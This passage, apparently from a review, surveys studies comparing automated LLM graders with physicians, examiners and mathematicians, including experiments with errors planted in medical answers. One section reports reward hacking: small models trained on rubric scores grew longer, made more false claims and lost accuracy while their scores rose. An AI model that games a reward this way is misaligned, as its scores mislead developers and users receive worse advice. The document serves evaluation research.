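Graders with similar F1 scores can differ considerably in how often they mark criteria as met. In the Chinese study, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. An answer that earned about half marks from a physician would typically have earned little more than a third from GPT-5.1. The ranking of systems was less affected, with GPT-5.1 and the grader trained on physicians' marks agreeing on four of the top five.

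Physicians also found some systems' answers much harder to mark than others. The macro-F1 between the two groups was 0.837 for answers from DeepSeek V3.2 but only 0.706 for those from Kimi K2.5. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low agreement to answers that were broadly sensible but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. The rubric had not settled whether such an answer "states" the warning, and an average over all 11 systems obscures this problem.

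### When the rubric itself is wrong

When a rubric is wrong, a grader can apply it exactly as a physician would and still give a bad answer a good score. Hisada and colleagues found that more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One rubric deducted eight points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another awarded seven points for advising a patient to stop a medicine and deducted ten for the same advice. Agreement statistics can't detect these errors, because the physician and the grader follow the same rubric.

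Other criteria were right only for a particular country. The rubric for a conversation about chest pain from Brazil gave nine points for telling the user to call the Brazilian emergency numbers. In the Japanese translation, the grader correctly gave these points to none of 54 AI answers. Physicians then rewrote the criterion to ask for 119, Japan's emergency number, and 48 of the same answers earned the points.

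A rubric also rewards answers for covering more points, which may not be a physician's aim. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from leading hospitals to answer 285 of their cases. Other physicians marked the answers, which met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria. GPT-5.2 met 52% of the criteria across the whole benchmark, even with GPT-5.1 as a strict marker. The score doesn't show whether the physicians missed important points or wrote shorter answers that left out less important ones.

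### What a reference answer adds

Without a rubric or a reference answer, a grader must rely on its own knowledge. If it can't answer the question, it has little basis for rejecting a plausible mistake, and if it shares the writer's misconception, it will tend to approve the mistake with confidence. A reference answer reduces this problem, but it can also lead the grader to reward answers that merely resemble the reference.

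In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions from Polish medical exams into open questions and collected answers from four models. Using the official answers, six medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged each answer as correct or incorrect. The answers were shorter than the research reports, but the experts still had to decide whether an answer worded differently from the official one meant the same thing.

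Cohen's kappa between the grader and the experts was 0.649 on 743 usable answers. Kappa among the experts was 0.921, but this was measured on only 15 control questions, after the researchers had removed one expert whose marks were out of line with the rest. The experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers and the grader accepted 270. These totals and the kappa of 0.649 imply that the grader and the experts disagreed on about 116 answers, including roughly 83 that the grader accepted and the experts rejected.

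A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. In some, the answer contained the expected phrase but then added something false. In others, it used medical terms that don't exist, often hybrids of Polish and English or Latin, or used real terms with the wrong meaning. The experts noticed these faults, but according to Lasik and colleagues, the grader relied more on surface overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors in the rest of the text. A long answer has much more room to include the expected phrase and still be wrong elsewhere.

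The grader wasn't wrong in every disagreement. Some answers addressed a reasonable reading of the question that the official answer didn't cover, and others were correct but less specific than the official one. The experts also discarded 167 of the 1,200 items because the questions were unclear or out of date.

### Judgments without a rubric or a reference

Automated graders do worse on technical work that has no agreed answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. In their August 2026 results, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, and most models' scores were hard to distinguish from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored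 near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

When researchers first scored the proposals on their own, they agreed only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, sometimes only to correct a misreading. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments that a researcher was confident about after discussion. It reached the human figure of 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The models therefore did poorly even on choices that experts found easier.

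Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions, choosing correctly in 69% of them. If those 74 are among the same 92 pairs, it chose correctly in only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight in those cases to how directly a proposal answered the question.

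A grader's preferences can also be strong and consistent without matching what experts value. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, compared two ways of having a language model analyse a collection of documents. One used a single prompt, and the other led the model through several steps, such as listing hidden assumptions and looking for what was missing. The documents came from machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the step-by-step analyses 16% to 32% higher, and graders based on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also favoured them. When the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only which analysis was better, models from two families chose the step-by-step version 96% of the time.

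Four experts compared the two analyses without knowing which was which, and they disagreed. Two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and stuck more closely to the facts, one preferred the step-by-step version for its deeper inferences, and one found no real difference. The automated graders had given the step-by-step version its highest marks for bringing out assumptions, but the experts who preferred the other version thought those assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. Four experts across three fields are too few to establish which version specialists generally prefer, but their responses show that specialists won't necessarily share a near-unanimous preference among automated graders.

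Taking a majority vote among several models may not help either, because models often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined seven sets of ratings on scales, mostly of essays and chatbot replies, and found in every set that the automated graders agreed more with one another than with the human ratings. They also found that language models from three companies repeated 96% of the errors that Jev, a classifier built for such decisions, had made with the most confidence. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Errors in the human ratings, or a shared tendency to mark low, could account for part of this.

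One of the seven sets contained answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human raters matched the average of their colleagues' ratings 55% of the time, and the three language models matched the human average 65% to 72% of the time. But some of the answers came from ChatGPT and the rest from Reddit users, and a rule based only on which of the two had written an answer matched the human average 68% of the time. None of the graders did significantly better than this rule.

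## Exams and mathematical proofs marked by professionals and by machines

Universities and examination boards routinely grade long answers using written criteria and fixed grade boundaries. Comparing their marks with an automated grader's shows the size and direction of the grader's errors, which a simple agreement rate does not. On both essays and proofs, the better automated graders come fairly close to the professionals' average mark, but they distinguish good work from bad less sharply.

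### Essay marks pulled towards the middle

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in 2026 by a Cambridge-led team, compares official and machine marks for 761 psychology essays that 125 undergraduates at three universities had already submitted for their degrees. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each essay out of 100. The team tried 27 prompts per model, which varied in how much of the rubric they included, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and whether the model had to score separate criteria first. They kept each model's best prompt and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

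The table compares the combined mark with the official one. There are five degree classes: First, Upper Second, Lower Second, Third and Fail.

| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Manchester Metropolitan supplied most of the essays, so agreement on degree class over the whole set is only about 44%. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because the team chose its prompts using a fifth of the same essays. The report doesn't establish why the universities differ so much, but the assignments, the students and local marking habits could all contribute.

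An average gap of 5.2 marks can easily change a student's class, because the middle degree classes are only ten marks wide. Giving every essay the average mark would produce the same gap if official marks followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.5. It would also produce a weighted kappa of zero, so the kappas in the table show that the models distinguished better essays from worse ones, though not very well.

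The models also used too little of the scale. Every model typically gave an essay with an official mark of 75 several marks fewer, and an essay with a 50 several more. Some prompts included a warning about this tendency, but even the best of these prompts didn't remove it.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found a stronger version of the same pattern. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, with the essays chosen to cover a wide range of marks. The human markers' average was 66.1, and the models' averages ranged from 3.6 marks below that to 7.3 above, depending on the model and the prompt. On individual essays, machine marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. The researchers' statistical model predicts a machine mark about 16 higher for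 an essay that a human gave 50, and about 13 lower for one that a human gave 80, so the two essays would get about 66 and 67.

Some of this would also happen with a second human marker. Marks depend partly on luck, and the essays with the highest marks are more likely than others to have had a generous marker. If two people's marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, an essay that one person marks 15 above the average will typically get only 9 above it from the other. Neither study measured how closely two human markers agree. OpRaise says only that the correlation between human markers' scores is often moderate, and Kay and colleagues had one marker per essay.

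The machine marks also had a narrower spread than the human ones, which luck doesn't explain, since a second human would probably spread marks about as widely as the first. In OpRaise, the spread of a model's marks was 47% to 82% of that of the official marks. In the bioscience study, the figure was 28% to 76% on individual criteria. Part of the reason may be uncertainty, because a marker who can't tell how good an essay is will make the smallest average error by staying near the middle. OpRaise's weighted average favours this strategy because it gives more weight to models with smaller errors. The strategy is sensible for predicting marks but poor for finding the best and worst essays.

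Kay and colleagues gave the models human marks, with and without the marker's comments, but the improvement was modest and uneven. When the models had only the rubric and marked all the essays in one long conversation, their marks were generally the highest and the closest together.

The models were at least consistent. When OpRaise had them mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini and Claude gave identical marks at least 98% of the time. Each pair of models had a weighted kappa above 0.74, higher than the kappa between the combined mark and human markers at any of the three universities. Repeating the marking or adding another model would therefore not have revealed the problem.

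### Good style and weak substance

OpRaise also tested whether features of the writing predicted the marks. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences, used a wider range of words or linked their ideas more explicitly. Official marks were barely related to any of these features. If richer vocabulary were just a sign of a better essay, the human marks should show the connection too. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), a news item about the study, describes the pattern as rewarding "style over substance". The figures don't support a claim that strong, since even the most robust effect, that of vocabulary, was only small to medium.

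A Polish law exam shows how widely the quality of style and substance can differ in a single script. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three AI models in the 2025 qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The practical part gives candidates two hours to write a judgment on a case. The examining committee awards up to 90 points for substance, such as the choice of legal provisions and the logic of the argument, and up to 10 for language. Candidates need 50 points to pass, and a fundamental error disqualifies them whatever their score.

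| Model | Substance (out of 90) | Language (out of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 5 | 3 | 8 |

All three judgments scored zero for their use of legal provisions. Claude's judgment was grammatical and reached a largely correct decision, but it cited articles that don't exist and misread a central article. The committee gave it little credit for the decision because the exam mainly tests whether candidates can find the right law and apply it to the facts.

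Karp and colleagues also had language models grade written judgments, and report that the models' evaluations often diverged from the committee's. The committee marked only three AI scripts, all from models that are now old. That is enough to show what kinds of fault examiners penalise, but not how often an automated grader would miss them, so the evidence is too weak to support the paper's title. Agreement about style would be worth little on this exam, because language accounts for only a tenth of the points in the marking scheme.

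### Two kinds of gap in a proof

A proof can be well organised and correct in almost every sentence and still fail to prove its claim. The invented example below concerns graphs, here meaning sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph is connected if one can travel along the lines from any point to any other.

> **Claim.** If every point in a graph is joined to at least one other point, the graph is connected.
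>
> **Proof.** We use induction on the number of points, *n*. For *n* = 2, the two points must be joined, so the graph is connected. Now suppose the claim holds for graphs with *n* points, and let *G* be one in which every point is joined to another. By assumption, *G* is connected. Add a new point *v*. Since *v* must be joined to at least one other point, a line runs from *v* to some point of *G*. The larger graph is therefore connected, and the claim holds for *n* + 1 points.

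The claim is false. Four points joined in two separate pairs meet the condition, but no path connects the pairs. The proof fails at its last step, which shows that adding a point to a suitable smaller graph produces a connected graph, but not that every larger graph can be built this way. The two separate pairs can't be, because removing any point leaves its partner with no lines, so the remaining three points don't meet the condition.

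The text has the right format for a proof by induction and contains no miscalculation. To find the error, a grader has to ask which graphs the construction leaves out, and nothing in the wording prompts that question.

Graders can also make the opposite mistake and penalise a harmless gap. To find the area under the curve 1/(1 + *x*²) over the whole number line, mathematicians often extend the problem to complex numbers and close the line with a large semicircle of radius *R*. Someone writing the proof may state only that the semicircle's contribution shrinks to zero as *R* grows. A specialist can supply the reason at once. The arc has length π*R* and the function's size there is at most 1/(*R*² − 1), so the contribution is at most π*R*/(*R*² − 1), which shrinks to zero. A grader that expects every step in writing might deduct marks for leaving this out.

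Both proofs have a gap, but only the second can be repaired by adding a line, and that line is routine. To tell the two cases apart, a grader has to try to fill each gap, which requires knowledge of the subject.

### Leniency and harshness on university proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured both mistakes on AI-written proofs. Five AI models each attempted all 272 problems, which came from ten branches of mathematics at the level of late undergraduate or early graduate courses. The 48 human markers had at least taken doctoral-level courses, and they spent more than 1,000 hours on the work. Where possible, two of them marked each problem and a third settled disagreements. They gave full credit to any complete proof, even if it used an unexpected method.

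The scale ran from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 meant a sound proof with one small oversight, such as an unexplained detail, and 0.75 meant a proof with a minor but real error. Gonzalez and colleagues counted 0.9 or above as a pass. Seven automated graders then scored the same proofs with the same rubrics. Computer-checked proofs would have avoided the need for judgment, but the researchers decided against them, partly because a model can prove a formal statement that differs from the original question.

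The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The study's leniency rate is the share of the proofs the experts failed that the automated grader passed. Its harshness rate is the share of the proofs the experts passed that the grader failed, which is the false alarm rate if the experts' verdicts are taken as correct. The table applies the published rates to a batch of 1,000 proofs, of which the experts pass 677 and fail 323.

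| Grader | Overall pass rate | Leniency rate | Experts failed, grader passed | Experts passed, grader failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 123 | about 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 128 | 83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 242 | about 17 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', partly because its two kinds of mistake cancelled out. It would pass 128 proofs that the experts failed and fail 83 that they passed, a net difference of only 45. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but its pass rate was further from the experts', so a developer who compared only overall pass rates would choose the worse grader.

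All of these graders are older than the strongest current models, and we can infer little about better models from Llama 4 Maverick's result. But even GPT-5.2 Pro passed more than a third of the proofs that the experts rejected.

How leniently the models graded varied by branch of mathematics. In combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging finite sets, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, which includes the semicircle method, Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 lower than the experts on average, and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted implicit steps in standard integrals while the models required full derivations.

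These differences may partly reflect the quality of the proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that wrote them, wrote passing proofs for 100% of the problems on ordinary differential equations but only 27% of those in combinatorics. A grader that gave every proof full marks would show no inflation in a subject where all the proofs were perfect and a lot in one where most were wrong. Some branches also had few problems. When the researchers checked whether solutions were already online, they could classify 214 of the 272 problems, and only six of those were in complex analysis.

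Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more typeset formulas, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores, so notation can't explain most of the leniency.

Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric, in which they told graders to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and the researchers conclude that the model's own standard for a good proof overrides such instructions. The comparison is a weak test of that conclusion because the experts had marked only with the original rubric. A grader that followed the stricter instructions should have given marks further from the experts'.

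### Three causes of disagreement

An automated grader's mark may differ from a professional's because the grader misses an error, detects it but weights it differently, or doesn't follow the profession's conventions about what a script must contain. The mark alone doesn't show which of these happened, but the grader's comments sometimes do.

One graph theory problem in Gonzalez and colleagues' study asked for the dual of a graph drawn on a flat surface. The dual has one point for each region of the drawing and one line crossing each original line. The construction requires the original graph to be connected, but one proof omitted this assumption. The human expert gave the proof 0.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9 and praised its structure without mentioning the missing assumption.

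On an analysis problem, by contrast, GPT-5.2 Pro pointed out that a construction failed for half of the required cases but awarded 0.5 because the other half worked. Gonzalez and colleagues consider this too generous. In their main procedure, the graders gave a score before explaining it, so GPT-5.2 Pro may have found the flaw only after giving the score. But the researchers also found generous scores alongside accurate criticism in runs where the models could comment first.

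*RealMath-Eval* provides cleaner examples because its graders always had to analyse an answer before scoring it. The study covers 224 high-school students' answers to 14 exam problems. The graders had a reference answer and a rubric that assigned marks to each step. In one trigonometry answer, the student wrote 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini 3 Pro classed this as a major error but gave credit for later steps because they followed logically from the wrong function. It awarded 11 marks out of 14, while the official mark was 2. In an answer about sequences, Gemini identified that the student had checked only the first few terms and had added up a series wrongly, but it still awarded 10 marks out of 14, compared with an official mark of 5.

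One geometry answer shows how marking conventions affect scores. The student gave the correct area of a triangle but left out several steps that the rubric required, including the reason only one such triangle exists. Gemini inferred that the student had done the missing algebra and awarded all 14 marks. The official mark was 9 because the examiner marked only what was on the page. Someone who only wanted to know the area might prefer Gemini's mark. Conventions can also make professionals more generous, as when mathematicians accept a statement about the semicircle without justification.

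The researchers examined 64 answers on which Gemini's mark differed from the official one by at least two points. They attributed 26 of the disagreements to the severity of an error, 20 to logical rigour and 18 to norms about how much working to show. These categories don't match the three causes exactly. A disagreement about rigour, for instance, can arise because the grader missed a gap or because it noticed the gap and deducted too little, as in the answer about sequences. Still, the counts suggest that better error detection would remove only some of the disagreements.

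Without examples, the four graders in the study matched the official mark on 26% to 38% of answers and were wrong by two or more marks on 26% to 49%. When the researchers included two marked answers to the same problem in the prompt to show how professionals weigh errors, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus still matched the official mark less than 40% of the time.

The human markers agreed with each other much more closely. A second person marked 50 of the answers with the same rubric and gave the same mark on 82% of them. Judging from the study's figures, the two markers differed by one mark on the other nine. Their agreement probably reflects shared conventions as well as accurate reading. The researchers also corrected mistakes in some of the official marks while reviewing the disagreements.

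Students' answers also seem harder for these models to grade than AI-written ones. Gemini matched the human mark on 68% of 224 AI-written solutions to the same problems, compared with 38% of the students' answers. Untidy presentation seems to explain little of the difference. The researchers rewrote 72 student answers that Gemini had misgraded by at least two marks, using a standard format and keeping the reasoning unchanged, and Gemini still misgraded 64 of them by that much.

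## Experiments with errors planted in good answers

When a grader and a professional give an answer different marks, either could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting one error in a good answer and having the grader score both versions. They know what they changed, so they know whether the score should fall without asking a professional. The two versions are also nearly identical in length, style and topic, so any difference in score comes either from the error or from inconsistent grading.

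Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. When a language model makes a mistake, a grader trained on similar text may make the same mistake and miss it, but a planted error may contradict facts the grader usually gets right. Natural errors, however, can come in groups. A model that is wrong about a disease may get the drug, the dose and the follow-up wrong, which gives the grader three chances to notice a problem, compared with one for a single planted error.

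Software engineers have planted faults in programs since the 1970s to see whether the programs' tests detect them. *RubricCraft* (2026), which tests and repairs rubrics in a similar way, cites evidence that tests that detect planted faults also tend to detect real ones. That evidence comes from program code and may not apply to medical advice.

### Thirteen kinds of medical error

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, used planted errors to test the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. They began with a list of 13 types of error that earlier research had found in AI medical answers:

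- Factual errors are a wrong dose or schedule, a wrong threshold (the value at which a patient or doctor should act), a false or unsupported claim about a treatment, and an invented study.
- Errors about the patient are a drug that this patient shouldn't take, a wrong diagnosis, and an unfounded extra diagnosis.
- Errors of urgency are advice to seek care too late (under-triage) or sooner than necessary (over-triage).
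- Omissions are a missing step or safeguard, and a failure to ask for information that the answer depends on.
- Errors of confidence are more certainty than the evidence allows, and a claim stretched beyond the people it applies to.

The questions came from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional (tasks that clinicians bring to an AI system), and LiveMedBench (real cases collected from the internet). OpenAI's o3 model answered about 1,500 of the questions. Planting an error in an answer then took four steps.

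1. Two language models judged whether the answer had a suitable place for each type of error, and both had to agree.
2. Another model made a small edit that introduced the error, such as cutting a three-month course of a blood thinner to three weeks. If the answer gave the figure twice, the model had to change both, because a contradiction would give the error away.
3. A program checked the size of the edit. For a wrong dose, the edit could remove at most six tokens (words or pieces of words) and add at most six.
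4. A model reviewed the result and rejected it unless it contained exactly one error, of the right type, that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment and read naturally.

This produced 6,344 pairs of answers. Farrow and colleagues recruited 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers examined each of 117 pairs, with the change highlighted, and judged whether the error could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. They judged that it could in 80.3% of the 234 reviews.

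One edit changed advice about a child's ear infection to recommend aspirin instead of paracetamol or ibuprofen. Both reviewers said this could harm the child, and one named Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness linked to aspirin. Reviewers disagreed most about invented studies. In an answer about hair transplants, the edit attributed a correct success rate to a registry analysis that doesn't exist. A doctor thought the false evidence might persuade a patient to consent, while a physiotherapist thought it wouldn't change the patient's care.

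The reviewers saw the changes highlighted, so their verdicts measure how serious the errors were, not how many a clinician would have found in an ordinary reading.

### How often the score fell

An automated grader scored the two versions of each answer separately, using the benchmark's own rubric. The grader was GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional and GPT-4.1 for the other two benchmarks. Farrow and colleagues call a pair a win if the original answer scores higher, a loss if the flawed version does, and a tie if the scores are equal. They summarise the results as a paired AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which in this setting has a simple formula:

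paired AUROC = share of wins + ½ × share of ties

A grader gets 1 if it always gives the flawed version a lower score, and 0.5 if it picks a version at random or always gives both versions the same score.

| Benchmark | Wins | Ties | Losses | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

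Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks, so most of the planted errors did not lower the answer's score. The share of wins overstates how many errors the scores reflected, because inconsistent grading can produce wins as well as losses. A planted error should rarely improve an answer, so most losses are probably due to this inconsistency. When the researchers graded the HealthBench pairs again with the same model and settings, 13% of the pairs moved between win, tie and loss. If inconsistency favours each version equally often, it accounts for about 11 of the 31 percentage points of wins on HealthBench, and the scores reflected about 20% of the planted errors. The same calculation gives about 9% for LiveMedBench and 3% for HealthBench Professional.

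HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, which probably explains some of the difference. But longer rubrics do not necessarily catch errors better. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no better AUROC, because the extra criteria raised the flawed version's score almost as often as they lowered it.

Farrow and colleagues found that a newer grader did somewhat better on another set of HealthBench pairs, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with 0.61 for GPT-4.1. Gemini still gave the flawed version a lower score in only 40% of pairs. Stronger models are now available, but even a grader that noticed every error could deduct points only under the criteria it was given.

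The length of the answer also mattered. Errors in longer answers were less likely to lower the score, although the correlation was weak.

### An overdose that costs no points

The types of error that worried clinicians most did not always lower the score. The table shows seven of the 13 types. The clinicians' column gives the share of the 18 reviews per type in which a clinician judged that the error could change diagnosis or management. The other columns are for HealthBench.

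| Planted error | Clinicians: could change care | Flawed version scored lower | Paired AUROC | Rubric had no relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 73% | 0.846 | 24% |
| False treatment claim | 94% | 61% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient | 94% | 57% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Omission | 94% | 34% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 16% | 0.518 | 88% |
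| Invented study | 50% | 19% | 0.516 | 95% |

For the last column, three language models checked whether any criterion written for that question concerned the planted error. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that a good answer will mention when to call an ambulance, but it is much harder to foresee every number an answer might contain.

Even a hundredfold overdose can leave the score unchanged. In an invented example, a patient with a newly diagnosed underactive thyroid asks about treatment. The original answer recommends 50 micrograms of levothyroxine a day, a normal starting dose, and the flawed version recommends 5 milligrams.

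| Criterion | Points available | Original answer | Overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends levothyroxine | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Says to take it on an empty stomach | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recommends a blood test after six to eight weeks | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 17 |

The original answer and the version with the planted error both score 85%, whether a physician or a model applies the criteria. So GPT-4.1 can match physicians' marking on HealthBench even though its scores don't reflect most planted errors.

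Suppose the physician adds a fifth criterion, worth 5 points, for a starting dose in the normal range. The original answer now scores 22 out of 25, or 88%, and the answer with the overdose scores 17, or 68%. The dangerous answer would still score higher than a safe, brief answer that gave only the right drug and the right dose, which would get 13 points, or 52%. A heavy penalty for an overdose would fix this case, but the rubric would need similar criteria for every other drug an answer might mention.

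A general criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate" covers every dose in principle, but it doesn't help the grader find the error. HealthBench's general criteria did no better than chance on wrong doses and wrong thresholds.

Farrow and colleagues conclude that rubrics overlook errors mainly because they lack relevant criteria, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Criteria relevant to a wrong dose had an AUROC of only 0.62. This may be partly because the labelling models could count a criterion as relevant if it mentioned the drug, and an answer can meet the criterion "recommends levothyroxine" at any dose. Similarly, about two-thirds of omissions had a relevant criterion, but the score fell for only one-third. This fits the earlier finding that automated graders notice added errors in clinical notes much more often than missing facts.

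### Naming the error, or searching for evidence

To catch more of the errors, the researchers then turned their 13 error types into criteria worth −7 points each and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. With these criteria, it detected 91% of the invented studies, 86% of over-triage and 62% of the false treatment claims. It did much worse on wrong doses (31%), wrong thresholds (17%) and omissions (2%). Most of the criteria flagged fewer than 2% of the original answers, but the one for failing to ask for information flagged about 45%.

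The result for invented studies is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4.1 seems to have flagged almost any specific study that the researchers inserted, real or not. In 30 of the flawed answers, they replaced the invented study with a real one published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 flagged 29 of the 30 as fabricated. In one case, its explanation was that a study from 2026 couldn't exist because 2026 was in the future. When the researchers used real studies from before 2024, it still flagged 8 out of 10. The false alarm rate on the original answers was only 1%, perhaps because few of them cited a specific study.

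Their other remedy was to check claims against the web. GPT-4.1 split each answer into separate claims, about 32 on average, wrote a search query for each one and judged whether the results supported it. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, leaving out omissions because a missing statement can't be looked up. The extracted claims included the planted error in 88.7% of cases, and the system flagged 87.5% of those errors as unsupported, so it caught about 78% overall.

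But in 55.3% of the original answers, it also flagged the unedited version of the claim. If it flagged the other claims at the same rate, a flawed answer with 32 claims would produce about 18 flags, and only one would point to the planted error. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of the other flags could be correct, and someone would have to check each one to find out.

Better sources might reduce the false alarms. The researchers considered MedScore, a fact-checking system that searches a collection of medical texts, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, and checking them all would have exceeded their budget.

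### Training a model on rubric scores

Errors that don't lower a rubric score become a bigger problem when developers use the scores to train a model, because the model can learn to raise its score in ways that make its answers worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small Qwen models on medical and science questions, using an automated grader's rubric score as the reward. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the answers from before and after training.

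A weak grader caused some of the damage. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical training, it increasingly gave undeserved credit. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of its newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. It often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or for something the answer only implied. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

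The answers got worse even with the better grader. On the medical questions, the three stronger models chose the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by about 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise faults or require the grader to check whether claims are true carried 8.6%. During training the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. An automated system generated these rubrics. In HealthBench's rubrics, which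 physicians wrote, the imbalance is smaller, at 76% to 23%.

Only automated graders judged the answers, so no human expert has confirmed the decline in quality. In other studies, though, such graders have tended to favour longer and more detailed answers, so a general preference for length can't explain why they favoured the shorter ones here.

### Errors planted for journal reviewers

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes an experiment with one data science project. The researchers made seven copies, planted a different error in each, and had seven language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, grade every copy three times. The unaltered project averaged 95%. The only error that lowered the mark substantially was a script that generated random numbers and labeled them as data from the US Geological Survey. The errors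 that made little difference included a headline that misreported the main finding and a claim of cause and effect based on a statistical model that could only estimate an association.

Human reviewers have also missed most planted errors. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight errors to a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two errors, and 16% of them found none. *The Peer Review Process*, a review article, reports that no reviewer found more than five.

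Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger version in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. The average numbers of major errors they found in the three papers were 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0, or 29% to 33% of the nine in each.

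Some reviewers received training between papers, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but the training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Those who recommended rejection also found more errors overall. They may have read more carefully, but the counts may understate what some of them noticed, because a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list other errors.

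The reviewers' 29% to 33% measures something different from the similar 31% of HealthBench pairs in which the flawed answer scored lower. A reviewer had to describe the error in writing, which is hard to do by luck, whereas a rubric score can fall by chance and the grader doesn't have to identify the error. The reviewers also faced 14 errors in a full-length paper, many of them flaws in study design, while each medical answer had one small change, often to a single number or phrase.

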